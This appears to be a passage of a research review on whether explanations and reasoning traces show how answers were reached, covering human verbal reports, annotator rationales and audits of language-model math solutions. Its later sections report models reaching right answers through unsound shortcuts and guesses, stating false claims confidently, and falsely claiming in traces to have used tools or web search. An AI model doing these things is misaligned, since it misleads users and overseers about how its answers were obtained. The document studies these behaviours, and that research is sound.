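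Under the model, the best reports come from people who think aloud as they work, saying whatever is on their mind without explaining it. This may slow them down a little but shouldn't change what they do. Asking for reasons can change it, because people then have to think about things they otherwise wouldn't have. Recall is also fairly good if the task was short and the question comes immediately afterwards. It gets worse if the experimenter waits, asks for a summary of many attempts, or asks what would have happened under other conditions. Leading questions also weaken the evidence, because a person who says "yes" when asked about a particular subgoal may be guessing. Someone who mentions the subgoal unprompted probably had it in mind.

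Ericsson and Simon argue that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review mostly asked people for things they could not remember. For example, nobody who read that the applicant had spilled coffee could remember how they would have rated her otherwise. They also point to a neglected detail in Maier's results, which is that people who said the solution came in a single step did not report the hint, while everyone who described more than one step did. The first group may have attended to the moving cord too briefly to remember it. On this account, people who cannot remember a cause have to infer one, and a twirling weight is an obvious candidate.

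Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell to show that statements made during a task can be accurate. People put the card where they had just said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is strong evidence of consistency, but a stated rule can match someone's choices without causing them. Think-aloud reports are also incomplete, because people tend to stop talking when the task becomes difficult and don't report steps they perform automatically.

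Nisbett and Wilson agree with the other side that people can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. The writer of text B could therefore truthfully report that he got remainder 2, even if he had no idea what made him think of looking for a cycle.

Most worked solutions in training data don't meet Ericsson and Simon's conditions, because people wrote them after finding the answer, for a reader, and often to give reasons. Some developers have paid experts to write down their thinking as they work. This comes closer, but writing for a reader still encourages them to explain.

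### Benny

An interviewer can also check an explanation by asking for more answers. Stanley Erlwanger did this in his 1973 case study of Benny, a twelve-year-old who was learning mathematics from individual worksheets and tests. Staff marked his work against an answer key, and he needed 80% to move on. His teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

Erlwanger asked Benny to write fractions as decimals and to explain how he did it. Benny added the top and bottom numbers and then put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2, 5/10 became 1.5 and 400/400 became 8.00. He gave 0.3 + 0.4 as 0.07 because each number had one digit after the point, so he thought the answer needed two. Counting digits is correct for multiplication, where 0.3 × 0.4 is 0.12, so a page of decimal multiplications would not have revealed a problem.

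Benny's marked work recorded only whether his answers matched the key, but the interviews also showed what he thought made an answer right. He had noticed that an answer could be marked wrong even if it was equivalent to the one in the key, and he concluded that mathematics was a collection of arbitrary rules for finding whatever answer was in the key.

Benny's rules were wrong, but his explanations accurately described how he got his answers, and someone who knew the rules could predict his mistakes on new fractions. Text D, by contrast, is sound but misrepresents how its writer got the answer. Benny's explanations also pass Nisbett and Wilson's test, since no outsider would have guessed that his rules turn 400/400 into 8.00. One pupil's case can't establish how common this is, but it shows that an unsound explanation may be better evidence than a sound one of how its writer reached the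 answer.

### Explanations from annotators

Developers also collect explanations in bulk by paying annotators to label texts and say why each label is right. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that such explanations often fail to record the reasoning behind the label. People can predict things they can't explain. Most know that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. Annotators also write explanations for wrong labels, so an explanation alone doesn't show that its writer had good grounds.

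Even good explanations are incomplete. Tan gives the example of a claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The source text names the album in one sentence and says in the next that "it" came out on July 1, 1997. Someone explaining why the text supports the claim might point out what "it" refers to, but won't add that 1997 is a year or set out the rules of logic. Other explanations don't explain the answer at all. In E-SNLI, a dataset in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, a premise describes bikers on a stone road with spectators watching. It clearly follows that the bikers are on a stone road, but the annotator's explanation is that the spectators imply a bike competition. Tan doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

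The wording of the request also affects what annotators highlight. One sentiment project asked them to highlight the most important words in a film review that would tell someone to see the film, while another asked for all words that reflected a text's sentiment. Neither project asked annotators how they arrived at the label.

Highlighted passages, which researchers call rationales, are easier to test than free text. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, gave models only the highlighted words and measured how well they could still predict the label. Their sufficiency score for an example is

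sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p_full − p_highlighted),

where p_full is the probability that the model gives its predicted label after seeing the whole text, and p_highlighted is the probability it gives the same label after seeing only the highlights. If the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.40, the score is 0.45. In the *No Way Out* example, the annotator's highlights left out the album's title, and the score was 0.005.

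Highlights can score high without being informative. In a dataset of personal attacks, annotators highlighted nothing in harmless comments, yet one of these empty rationales scored 0.971. The model predicted "no attack" by default, so it could get the label right without any evidence. A low score can also result from a gap in what the model has learned. One annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying" to show that two sentences contradicted each other. Those words are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the model had not learned the distinction.

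Carton and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on six datasets, using a language model called RoBERTa. By this measure, the rationales were good for fact-checking, reading comprehension and long film reviews, mixed for E-SNLI, and poor for short film reviews and personal attacks. The result for short reviews is weak evidence about annotators' explanations, because an algorithm built those rationales from people's ratings of individual phrases.

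Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, looked more closely at the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC. A model trained on full texts got 68% of answers right when it read the full text and 74% when it read only the sentences annotators had highlighted. Limiting the text to the highlights removed distractions more often than it removed necessary information. Of the 26% of questions the model got wrong from the highlights alone, it got 27% right from the full text.

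A model trained on the words highlighted in E-SNLI predicted the labels almost perfectly, which Carton, Kanoria and Tan attribute mainly to label leakage. Annotators had received different highlighting instructions depending on the label they chose, so the pattern of highlights could reveal the label even where the words did not support it. Highlights can therefore be enough to predict a label without justifying it. Their being enough is even weaker evidence of how the annotator reached the label, since an annotator can decide on a hunch and then find the right sentence.

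### What readers infer from a trace

When the author is a model, researchers can delete a sentence from its reasoning trace and see what it writes instead. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used this method to test whether readers can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 grade-school maths problems, then deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the same model write the later sentence again. They switched off random sampling so that only the deletion could change the result. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases of change or no change.

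From these results they made 50 questions, each with four marked sentences as options. Deleting only one of the four changed the target. Participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin. The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

Participants averaged 29.0% correct, against 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question made a detectable difference. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen result is below chance, which suggests that readers shared wrong expectations and weren't just guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same option, that option was correct 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

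In one test example, the problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, because deleting it changes what the model writes next. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that restates the numbers, but the model can still find them in the problem if that sentence is deleted. In another question, deleting the opening "Okay, let's see" led the model to state its total where it had originally stopped to check it.

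The participants were therefore predicting what would change the next sentence, not finding the premises that support it. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either may have no effect even though the model needs one of them. The low scores show that people who read a trace as an ordinary argument are poor at telling which sentences affected the ones that followed. They don't show that the traces were unsound or that the answers didn't depend on them. Levy and colleagues used only easy problems and two models. Readers might do better where a later step needs a number that appears only in an earlier one.

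### Explanations as teaching material

People can learn from an explanation even if we doubt that it describes how its writer reached the answer. The professor's story about monkeys would help someone else solve the two-cord problem, whether or not it reflects how he solved it. Benny's explanations were accurate about his own thinking, but a pupil who copied them would learn bad arithmetic.

Annotators' rationales have helped models in the same way. Carton and colleagues trained models to pick out the passages annotators had highlighted. Their methods included ignoring unhelpful rationales and penalising omissions more heavily. Accuracy improved by about 3% on MultiRC and 0.4% on E-SNLI, although nobody had established that the annotators used those passages to choose their labels.

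## How often correct answers come without a sound derivation

Much of the newer training text comes from models, and developers often filter it by checking only the final answer. The number of unsound solutions that pass this filter depends on the guess rate and on how many attempts were sound, and developers rarely know either. An audit doesn't require these figures, because experts read solutions with correct answers and count those whose steps don't establish the answer.

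### Competition and research problems

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) audited DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards for right answers. Its dataset, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 problems; 146 ask for an answer and the rest for a proof. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience marked the reasoning using the official solutions, and different students reviewed each annotation over three rounds. The models got 117 of the 146 answers right (80.1%), but the reasoning was sound in only 58 of those 117 (49.6%).

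The share of right answers with sound reasoning varied with the source of the problems. It was 28 of 52 on the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad and 0 of 13 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). With only 13 answers, the true IMO rate could still be as high as about 20%. The remaining problems came from OpenMathReasoning, a collection that developers reportedly use for fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from it contain flaws, but in their table 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning. If the table is correct, 22 of 52 right answers (42%) had flawed reasoning and would have passed a check of the final answer.

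A solution counted as unsound if it contained even one miscalculation or misused inequality, circular reasoning, or what the annotators called "solution by guess", where the writer generalises from examples. So the 59 unsound solutions were not all guesses.

Models with similar scores on final answers can differ widely in how often their reasoning justifies those answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs from six models. Thirteen judges, who were all former IMO contestants or had reached the last stage of their country's selection, marked each proof as valid or invalid. For 112 problems from a benchmark that scores only final answers, the corpus includes only solutions with the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy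 and o3 lost almost 30%.

Some of these right answers came from repeated attempts, because Dekoninck and colleagues let a model try again if its answer was wrong. That may have let in more lucky solutions, since a model that usually fails at a problem is more likely to have guessed when it finally gets it right. Models admitted that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 invalid proofs, and 109 of those 114 came from o3.

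On research-level mathematics, newer models also do better on short answers than on proofs. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write problems in their own fields. Each mathematician grades the proofs for their own problems from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. Many problems also have follow-up questions with short answers that a program can check. A 2026 revision has 77 problems and results for models up to GPT-5.4, which gave a complete solution to 49% of the problems. On the 45 problems with both kinds of grading, it scored 75% on the short answers. The two percentages cover different sets of problems, so they are only roughly comparable. The correlation between short-answer scores and proof grades was 0.51.

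In one problem, models had to find a formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind with three edges, as a function of a whole number g. The follow-up questions asked for the values at g = 3, 8 and 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly computed the values at g = 2, 3 and 4, which are 2, 9 and 21, and wrote that the formula must be quadratic. But any three values fit some quadratic, so these didn't support the claim. The quadratic that fits them gives 119 at g = 8, but the correct value is 114. The model still earned credit for the 9 it had computed at g = 3.

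GPT-5 also fitted polynomials to computed values, but it first worked out from theory that the formula is a cubic whose coefficients depend on the remainder when g is divided by 6. Given that fact, enough computed values determine the formula, and GPT-5 got full marks.

Schmitt and colleagues found that flawed proofs were often hard to spot. A typical one contained a single false claim or extra assumption, which the model stated confidently and sometimes called a well-known result. Different models sometimes took the same shortcut, so a developer who accepts an answer because several models agree on it may be accepting a shared mistake.

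### Solution hacking

The students who marked MathOlympiadEval checked whether each step followed from the ones before. Ren and colleagues instead check whether a solution does the work that the problem was meant to test. They call a solution with the right answer a hack if, at an essential step, it replaces that work with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a legitimate method. They use three tests:

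- The shortcut must replace a step that the problem is meant to test, not an incidental one.
- It must bypass the skill in question. A method that differs from the official solution but exercises the same skill is not a hack.
- The reasoning must fail to establish the answer independently, for example by showing only that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

A chemistry example shows what the third test is for. A model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the percentage fit, and stopped. The percentage does rule out the carbonate (87% thallium) and the nitrate (77%), but the model never computed those values. In a similar problem with a different metal, a model derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Ren and colleagues count that solution as clean, although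 it also tests candidates.

They sort hacks into six categories. The table gives each category's share of the hacks that their automatic judge found in each subject.

| Category | What the solution does | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a number by repeated evaluation where the problem calls for analysis | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
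| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proof | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Takes a formula from memory or plausibility, then fits or checks it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks only that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

In one example of guessing from a pattern, a model lists the first six terms of a sequence as 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and the tenth as 16. It guesses that the nth term is n times the golden ratio (about 1.618), rounded down. Every multiplier from 1.6 to just under 1.667 gives the same seven values, so these values don't establish that the multiplier is the golden ratio. In a physics example of guessing a formula, a model has to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It gets stuck, remembers that the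 shape is a parabola, and adds a two-line justification.

To check the automatic judge, 21 experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a blind procedure. They found hacks in 35.2% of the solutions (45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics). Ren and colleagues had deliberately included many solutions that an earlier automatic auditor had flagged, so these rates are not estimates for solutions in general. Only one expert labelled each solution and later reviewed their own labels, so there is no figure for agreement between experts. The experts marked some cases as borderline.

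A panel of the same three models then judged 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to problems of olympiad level or harder. The panel was not given the reference answer or told whether the solution's answer was right. No model voted on its own solutions, so those counted as hacks only if the other two models both called them hacks. The panel found 63 of the 103 solutions that the experts had labeled hacks (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 they had labeled clean (17%). It agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, but a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed 65% of the time.

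The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition of a hack requires a correct answer. Part of the rise comes from the choice of models, because only leading models attempted the easy problems, while weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 were included on the harder sets. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

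Difficulty is only one factor. The panel flagged only 16% of solutions on PHYBench, one of the hardest sets, but 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for and check than symbolic formulas. This would fit the earlier point that the guess rate depends on the answer's format.

The share of hacks among right answers is more relevant to a developer with an answer key. It ranges from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, and seven of the eleven models are between 17% and 24%. Both extremes are uncertain. Gemini is on the judging panel, so its solutions were flagged only if both other judges agreed, while for most models two votes out of three were enough. GPT-4.1 got only 10.1% of the problems right, so its 44.1% is based on roughly 30 answers.

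For some models, filtering solutions with an answer key doesn't reduce the share of hacks. Ren and colleagues' figures imply that Claude Opus 4.7's flagged solutions had the right answer 43% of the time and its clean ones 42%, so keeping only the right answers leaves the share of hacks at 21%. The filter works better for GPT-4.1, whose flagged solutions were right 7% of the time and its clean ones 14%, but it only reduces the share from 60% to 44%.

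Newer model versions usually had fewer hacks. On a common set of problems, the hack rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three versions of GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% in the fourth.

Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged only 32 clean solutions. But a judge with the same error rates would overcount hacks whenever the true rate was below about 30%. If 10% of solutions were hacks, for example, it would flag about 21%. The error rates must also vary, since a judge that flags 2.2% of easy solutions can't be wrongly flagging 17% of the clean easy solutions.

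A second calculation gives better evidence that the earlier auditor's rates were too low. Ren and colleagues measured how often experts found hacks among the solutions the auditor had flagged and among those it had cleared, then weighted the two groups by their share of the full collection. For the three models with expert labels, the estimated rate of hacks rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The other eight models have no expert labels, so it is less clear whether their rates are too low.

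Some hacks are sound. In the search for six consecutive primes described earlier, for example, a match with the product proves the answer. Ren and colleagues say that this search meets all three of their tests. It arguably meets the first two, since it replaces whatever number theory the problem was meant to test, but it does not meet the third. Bisection can also be sound. A continuous function that changes sign between two points has a root between them, so a careful bisection proves that there is a root within the stated precision.

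This probably doesn't change the overall result much. Numerical search and enumeration together make up about 11% of the hacks, so most would remain even if every search were conclusive. The categories are rough, though, since the early auditor and an expert chose the same one only 48% of the time when both called a solution a hack.

Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on 226 solutions with right answers. It found a faulty step in 53% of the solutions their audit had called clean, and none in 15% of the hacks. The audit's rates are therefore not comparable with the 49.6% from MathOlympiadEval, where one faulty step failed a solution.

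Ren and colleagues also tested whether models took shortcuts on problems they could have solved properly. In 1,008 attempts at hard problems, they told the three panel models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of these instructions, the share of solutions flagged by the panel fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of solutions that were both right and unflagged fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had been able to derive the answers they were guessing, this share should have risen. It did rise on competition mathematics, from 51.9% to 56.2% under a different version of the instructions, so the models could sometimes have derived their answers to those problems. The instructions also told the models what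 the panel would object to, so part of the drop in flagged solutions may come from better presentation.

### How far to trust the graders

Experts agree more readily on whether a proof works than on what is wrong with it. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming the judges' mistakes are independent. But most disagreements arose because one judge missed an error, and both can miss a subtle one, so the true rate may be higher. When several mathematicians graded the same IMProofBench solutions, they agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. They gave the same grade on a 0–3 scale in 56.2% of comparisons.

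Two other studies compare automatic graders with experts on a finer scale. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses 435 model-written proofs, which five experts scored from 0 to 7. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 exam answers from high-school students.

| Study | What the graders decide | Agreement between people | A leading automatic grader's agreement with people |
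|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Whether a proof is valid | 90.4% | 89.3% (GPT-5) |
| Ma and colleagues | Score from 0 to 7, within one point | 87.5% | 76.5% (o3, with a reference solution and marking scheme) |
| Mao and colleagues | Exact exam score | 82.0% | 37.9% (Qwen 3.5 Plus) |
| Ren and colleagues | Hack or clean | No second expert | 75.4% (panel) |

GPT-5's result in the first row is close to human agreement, but weaker models did much worse on the same test. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, which is lower than the 64% a grader would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% were valid. Three of the four models that graded both their own proofs and others' were least accurate on their own. For example, o3 correctly graded 76.9% of its own proofs and 84.8% to 87.8% of the other models'. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly graded 91.6% of o3's proofs, so they were not simply hard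 to grade. A model that filters its own solutions is therefore likely to make more mistakes than its general accuracy suggests.

Automatic graders tend to give scores that are too high. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six models that Ma and colleagues tested overscored by an average of 0.9 to 2.6 points out of 7. These are large errors, since the experts' average scores ranged from 1.26 to 3.09 depending on the competition. With both aids, o3 had almost no average tendency to score too high or too low, but GPT-4o still gave 1.8 points too many. The experts had used the same marking schemes, which may have made it easier for graders with those schemes to match their scores.

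*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways graders accept flawed proofs. Some repeat the faulty argument and approve it. Others notice a gap, fill it with their own argument, and give the proof credit for it. One of the paper's prompts uses this second habit by telling the grader to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

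Naik and colleagues tested how well six models judged olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. Each model's score was the average of the share of valid proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they depended heavily on the prompt. A stricter step-by-step prompt made the models reject many more valid proofs, and GPT-5.2's score dropped by 27.3%.

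Ren and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their early auditor, which tended to accept text that looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had done the work. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The auditor accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. Checking automatic judges against each other didn't reveal such mistakes. In one comparison, Gemini and Claude agreed on 92.5% of solutions, but Gemini's agreement with the experts was only in the low seventies.

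Automatic graders do worse on real students' answers than on model-written ones. Mao and colleagues compared the 224 exam answers with 224 model-written answers to the same problems. Experts scored both sets, and the automatic graders had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts' score exactly on 67.6% of the model-written answers but only 37.7% of the students'. It was off by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' answers. Two people who scored a sample of 50 never differed by that much.

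In 26 of those 64 cases, Gemini misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20 it graded gaps in the logic too leniently, and the remaining 18 resulted from unusual formatting or skipped steps. Human-written solutions in training data often skip steps too, so a grader that works well on model-written text may not filter human-written solutions reliably.

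### Sound solutions of unknown provenance

More accurate graders would give better estimates of soundness, but they would not show how a model reached its answer. In the Open Proof Corpus, for example, Dekoninck and colleagues used 114 problems from PutnamBench, a set of university-level competition problems. When a problem had a final answer, they included it in the prompt to match the conditions for models that write formal proofs. Almost 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs were valid, but where the prompt gave the answer, the model had not needed its proof to find it.

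The trace can contain evidence that the final solution leaves out. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) used a model to check other models' traces for signs of guessing, among other things. It reports that every reasoning model it investigated sometimes gave an answer that differed from the conclusion of its trace, and that hesitant traces often led to confident answers.

Models sometimes write that they are guessing. One model in Ren and colleagues' audit wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", before it proposed and checked a candidate. But the absence of such a remark doesn't show that a model derived its answer, and traces can be wrong about what the model did. The FlagEval team found that many leading models wrote that they had searched the web or used a tool when they had no such access. An auditor can disprove such a claim by checking the access settings,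 but has no similar record for checking whether a model worked something out.

The 58 sound solutions in MathOlympiadEval may therefore include some where the model settled on an answer before finding a valid argument for it. The 59 unsound ones may include real derivations with a slip or gap in the write-up. The models could have derived more or less than 49.6% of their correct answers, and rereading the 117 solutions would not show which.

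## Training on solutions written by human experts

Fine-tuning on solutions written by human experts has often made models worse at solving problems. A developer might prefer these solutions because they are mostly sound and their writers usually derived the answers, whereas many model-written solutions reach the right answer by unsound steps.

### What a finished solution leaves out

Suppose a textbook asks for all real solutions of 8x³ − 6x = 1 and prints this worked solution:

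Let x = cos θ. Since cos 3θ = 4 cos³θ − 3 cos θ, the equation becomes 2 cos 3θ = 1. This holds for θ = 20°, 100° and 140°, which give three different values of x. A cubic has at most three roots, so the solutions are cos 20°, cos 100° and cos 140°.

Every step in the textbook's solution is sound, but the textbook doesn't explain why it starts with the substitution. Someone who had never seen the trick would probably test simple fractions, none of which work. They might then try the general formula for cubics, which here leads to cube roots of complex numbers. Eventually they might notice that 8x³ − 6x is twice the expression in the triple-angle formula. The textbook leaves out this observation, which shows when the substitution is worth trying. The substitution doesn't help with 8x³ + 6x = 1, for example.

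Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that most written solutions to hard problems are like this. They describe how such a solution comes about as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a),

where q is the question, the z's are the writer's thoughts (including failed attempts and checks), the s's are the written steps and a is the answer. They call the sequence of z's the Meta Chain-of-Thought. For routine algebra the written steps are more or less how people find the answer, so a model can learn the method by imitation. For hard problems, the writer needs to know the whole approach before writing the first line.

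A model that trains on the textbook solution has to predict "Let x = cos θ" immediately after the question, without first writing out a search for that step. The usual argument for chain of thought is that going straight from question to answer can require an arbitrarily complex computation, which writing out the reasoning splits into smaller steps. Xiang and colleagues argue that going straight from a hard question to the first step of its solution can also be arbitrarily complex, and that writing out the search would split up that computation too.

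Their main example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns around one point of a finite set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats. Contestants had to prove that some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The proof starts from a line that splits the points roughly in half, and it takes a few sentences and no advanced mathematics. Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried convex hulls or graph theory, which didn't work. The proof is easy to find online, but there is little discussion of why the other approaches fail.

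As evidence, Xiang and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1 models, which write long traces and whose lead over other models mostly grew as problems got harder. This is only suggestive, because o1 differed from the other models in ways other than trace length. Wei and Kim's proof about backtracking also supports the argument, but it applies to a much simpler learner. If the main problem is that expert solutions leave out the search, solutions that include it should be much better training data.

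### Asking people to write down their search

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried to produce such solutions. They took 50 competition problems from an online forum and recruited former competitors, now students, professors and engineers, to solve them. The volunteers wrote four versions of the data:

- In version 1, they documented their thinking in great detail. They had instructions not to copy the style of reasoning models.
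- Version 2 divided each solution into labelled phases, such as "Let's consider a straightforward approach" and "But wait..." for an obstacle.
- Version 3 added a phase for simple special cases.
- Version 4 put the steps in an order in which someone might discover them. The volunteers had tended to state conclusions before the steps that supported them.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with no training in long reasoning, on each version. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, generated for the same 50 problems, and on solutions from an ordinary instruction-following model. They tested each model on 256 problems from two American school competitions, AIME and HMMT, with 64 attempts per problem.

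| Training data | Examples | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary model's solutions | 2,499 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| QwQ traces | 20 | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

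The model trained on 50 QwQ traces was right more than three times as often as any model trained on the human solutions. With 20 QwQ traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the base model got 5.4%, about the same as after training on version 1 of the human solutions. Revising those solutions didn't help. The majority answer was right on 39 problems with version 1 and 28 with version 3, though the difference may be partly noise.

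Du and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is uneven style. Several people wrote the human solutions, each in their own way, while traces from a single model are much more alike. A model trained on only 50 examples may not find a stable pattern in such varied text. When Du and colleagues had a model edit version 4, average accuracy rose to 7.8% with one prompt and 10.0% with another, which they attribute to more consistent structure. But the second prompt also cut the solutions' average length from 3,171 tokens to 1,367, so consistency wasn't the only thing that changed.

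They also varied the QwQ traces to see what made them useful. Traces that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones (21.2%), and removing the ten most common phrases such as "but wait" made little difference (18.7%). Adding such phrases to the human solutions in version 2 hadn't helped, and neither did having a model insert self-checks into the ordinary model's solutions. These phrases may accompany useful search in a trace without themselves helping the learner.

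The experiment doesn't rule out missing search as the explanation, because the volunteers may not have recorded their real searches. Du and colleagues observe that people usually write a solution after solving the problem informally. Version 4 arranged the steps in a plausible order of discovery, which may not be the actual one.

### Letting the model expand the expert's solution

Another approach is to have the model rewrite the expert's solutions while keeping their ideas. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) call their version Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL) in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*. They argue that expert solutions are too unlike anything the model would write to be used directly for fine-tuning. Experts skip steps that a human reader can fill in but the model needs to write out, and they omit the backtracking and self-correction that reasoning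 models rely on. Direct fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to cut short its own reasoning.

DAIL uses two copies of the same model. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, also sees the expert solution. With an ordinary model, the teacher can just write a detailed solution as though it had no help. Reasoning models tend to mention the expert solution anyway and to check their work less. For these, the student proposes each token, and the teacher replaces any token to which it assigns less than a set probability. The result mostly reads like the student's own work but stays close to the expert's argument. In one geometry problem, the expert assumes that an angle is acute, and the expanded version explains why.

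The expansion creates a new problem, because the teacher knows where the argument has to end up. In another example, a derivation produces an expression with an irrational part that the correct answer doesn't have, and the model ignores that part. Mendes and colleagues call this a rationalisation shortcut. To discourage it, they use a third copy of the model, the negative reference, which sees only a list of the expert's key intermediate results. With so little to go on, it tends to jump from one result to the next. At each token, the student minimises

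KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ · KL(student ‖ negative reference),

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the second term. The student learns to write like the teacher, but less so where the negative reference would write the same thing.

Suppose the next token will either start a justification or jump to the result. The teacher gives each option a probability of 0.5, while the negative reference gives the jump 0.9 and the justification 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to the teacher's squared, divided by the negative reference's. The resulting weights are 0.25/0.9, or 0.28, for the jump and 0.25/0.1, or 2.5, for the justification, so the student should jump only 10% of the time. Without the second term, it would match the teacher and jump half the time.

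Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts, using solutions from a community website. They also trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on 669 olympiad proofs by a coach of the US team. Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts gets the right answer. Their method, DAIL, improved pass@128 by up to 31%, and the Qwen3 models matched their earlier performance with about half as many tokens. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 directly on the expert solutions lowered its performance below that of the untrained model, as did STaR's method of giving the model only the final answer as a hint.

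The choice of loss mattered too. With the standard fine-tuning loss, models trained on either the expert solutions or the expanded ones did best on the training problems but got worse on new ones. DAIL's models did less well on the training problems and better on new ones, as we would expect if they had memorised fewer shortcuts. But the losses also differ in that DAIL's matches the teacher's full set of probabilities, while the standard loss uses only the tokens the teacher wrote.

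Pass@128 counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts gives the right answer, so lucky guesses can raise it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 blind guesses would include the right one 12% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 128 guesses would find nearly every answer. On this set, with the longest token limit, DAIL raised Qwen3's pass@128 from 93.4% to 96.0%, while the model's single-attempt accuracy fell from 55.1% to 54.7%. The gains in pass@128 show that the models reach right answers on more problems, but not that they work out more answers by reasoning.

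### Using expert solutions as hints or targets for single steps

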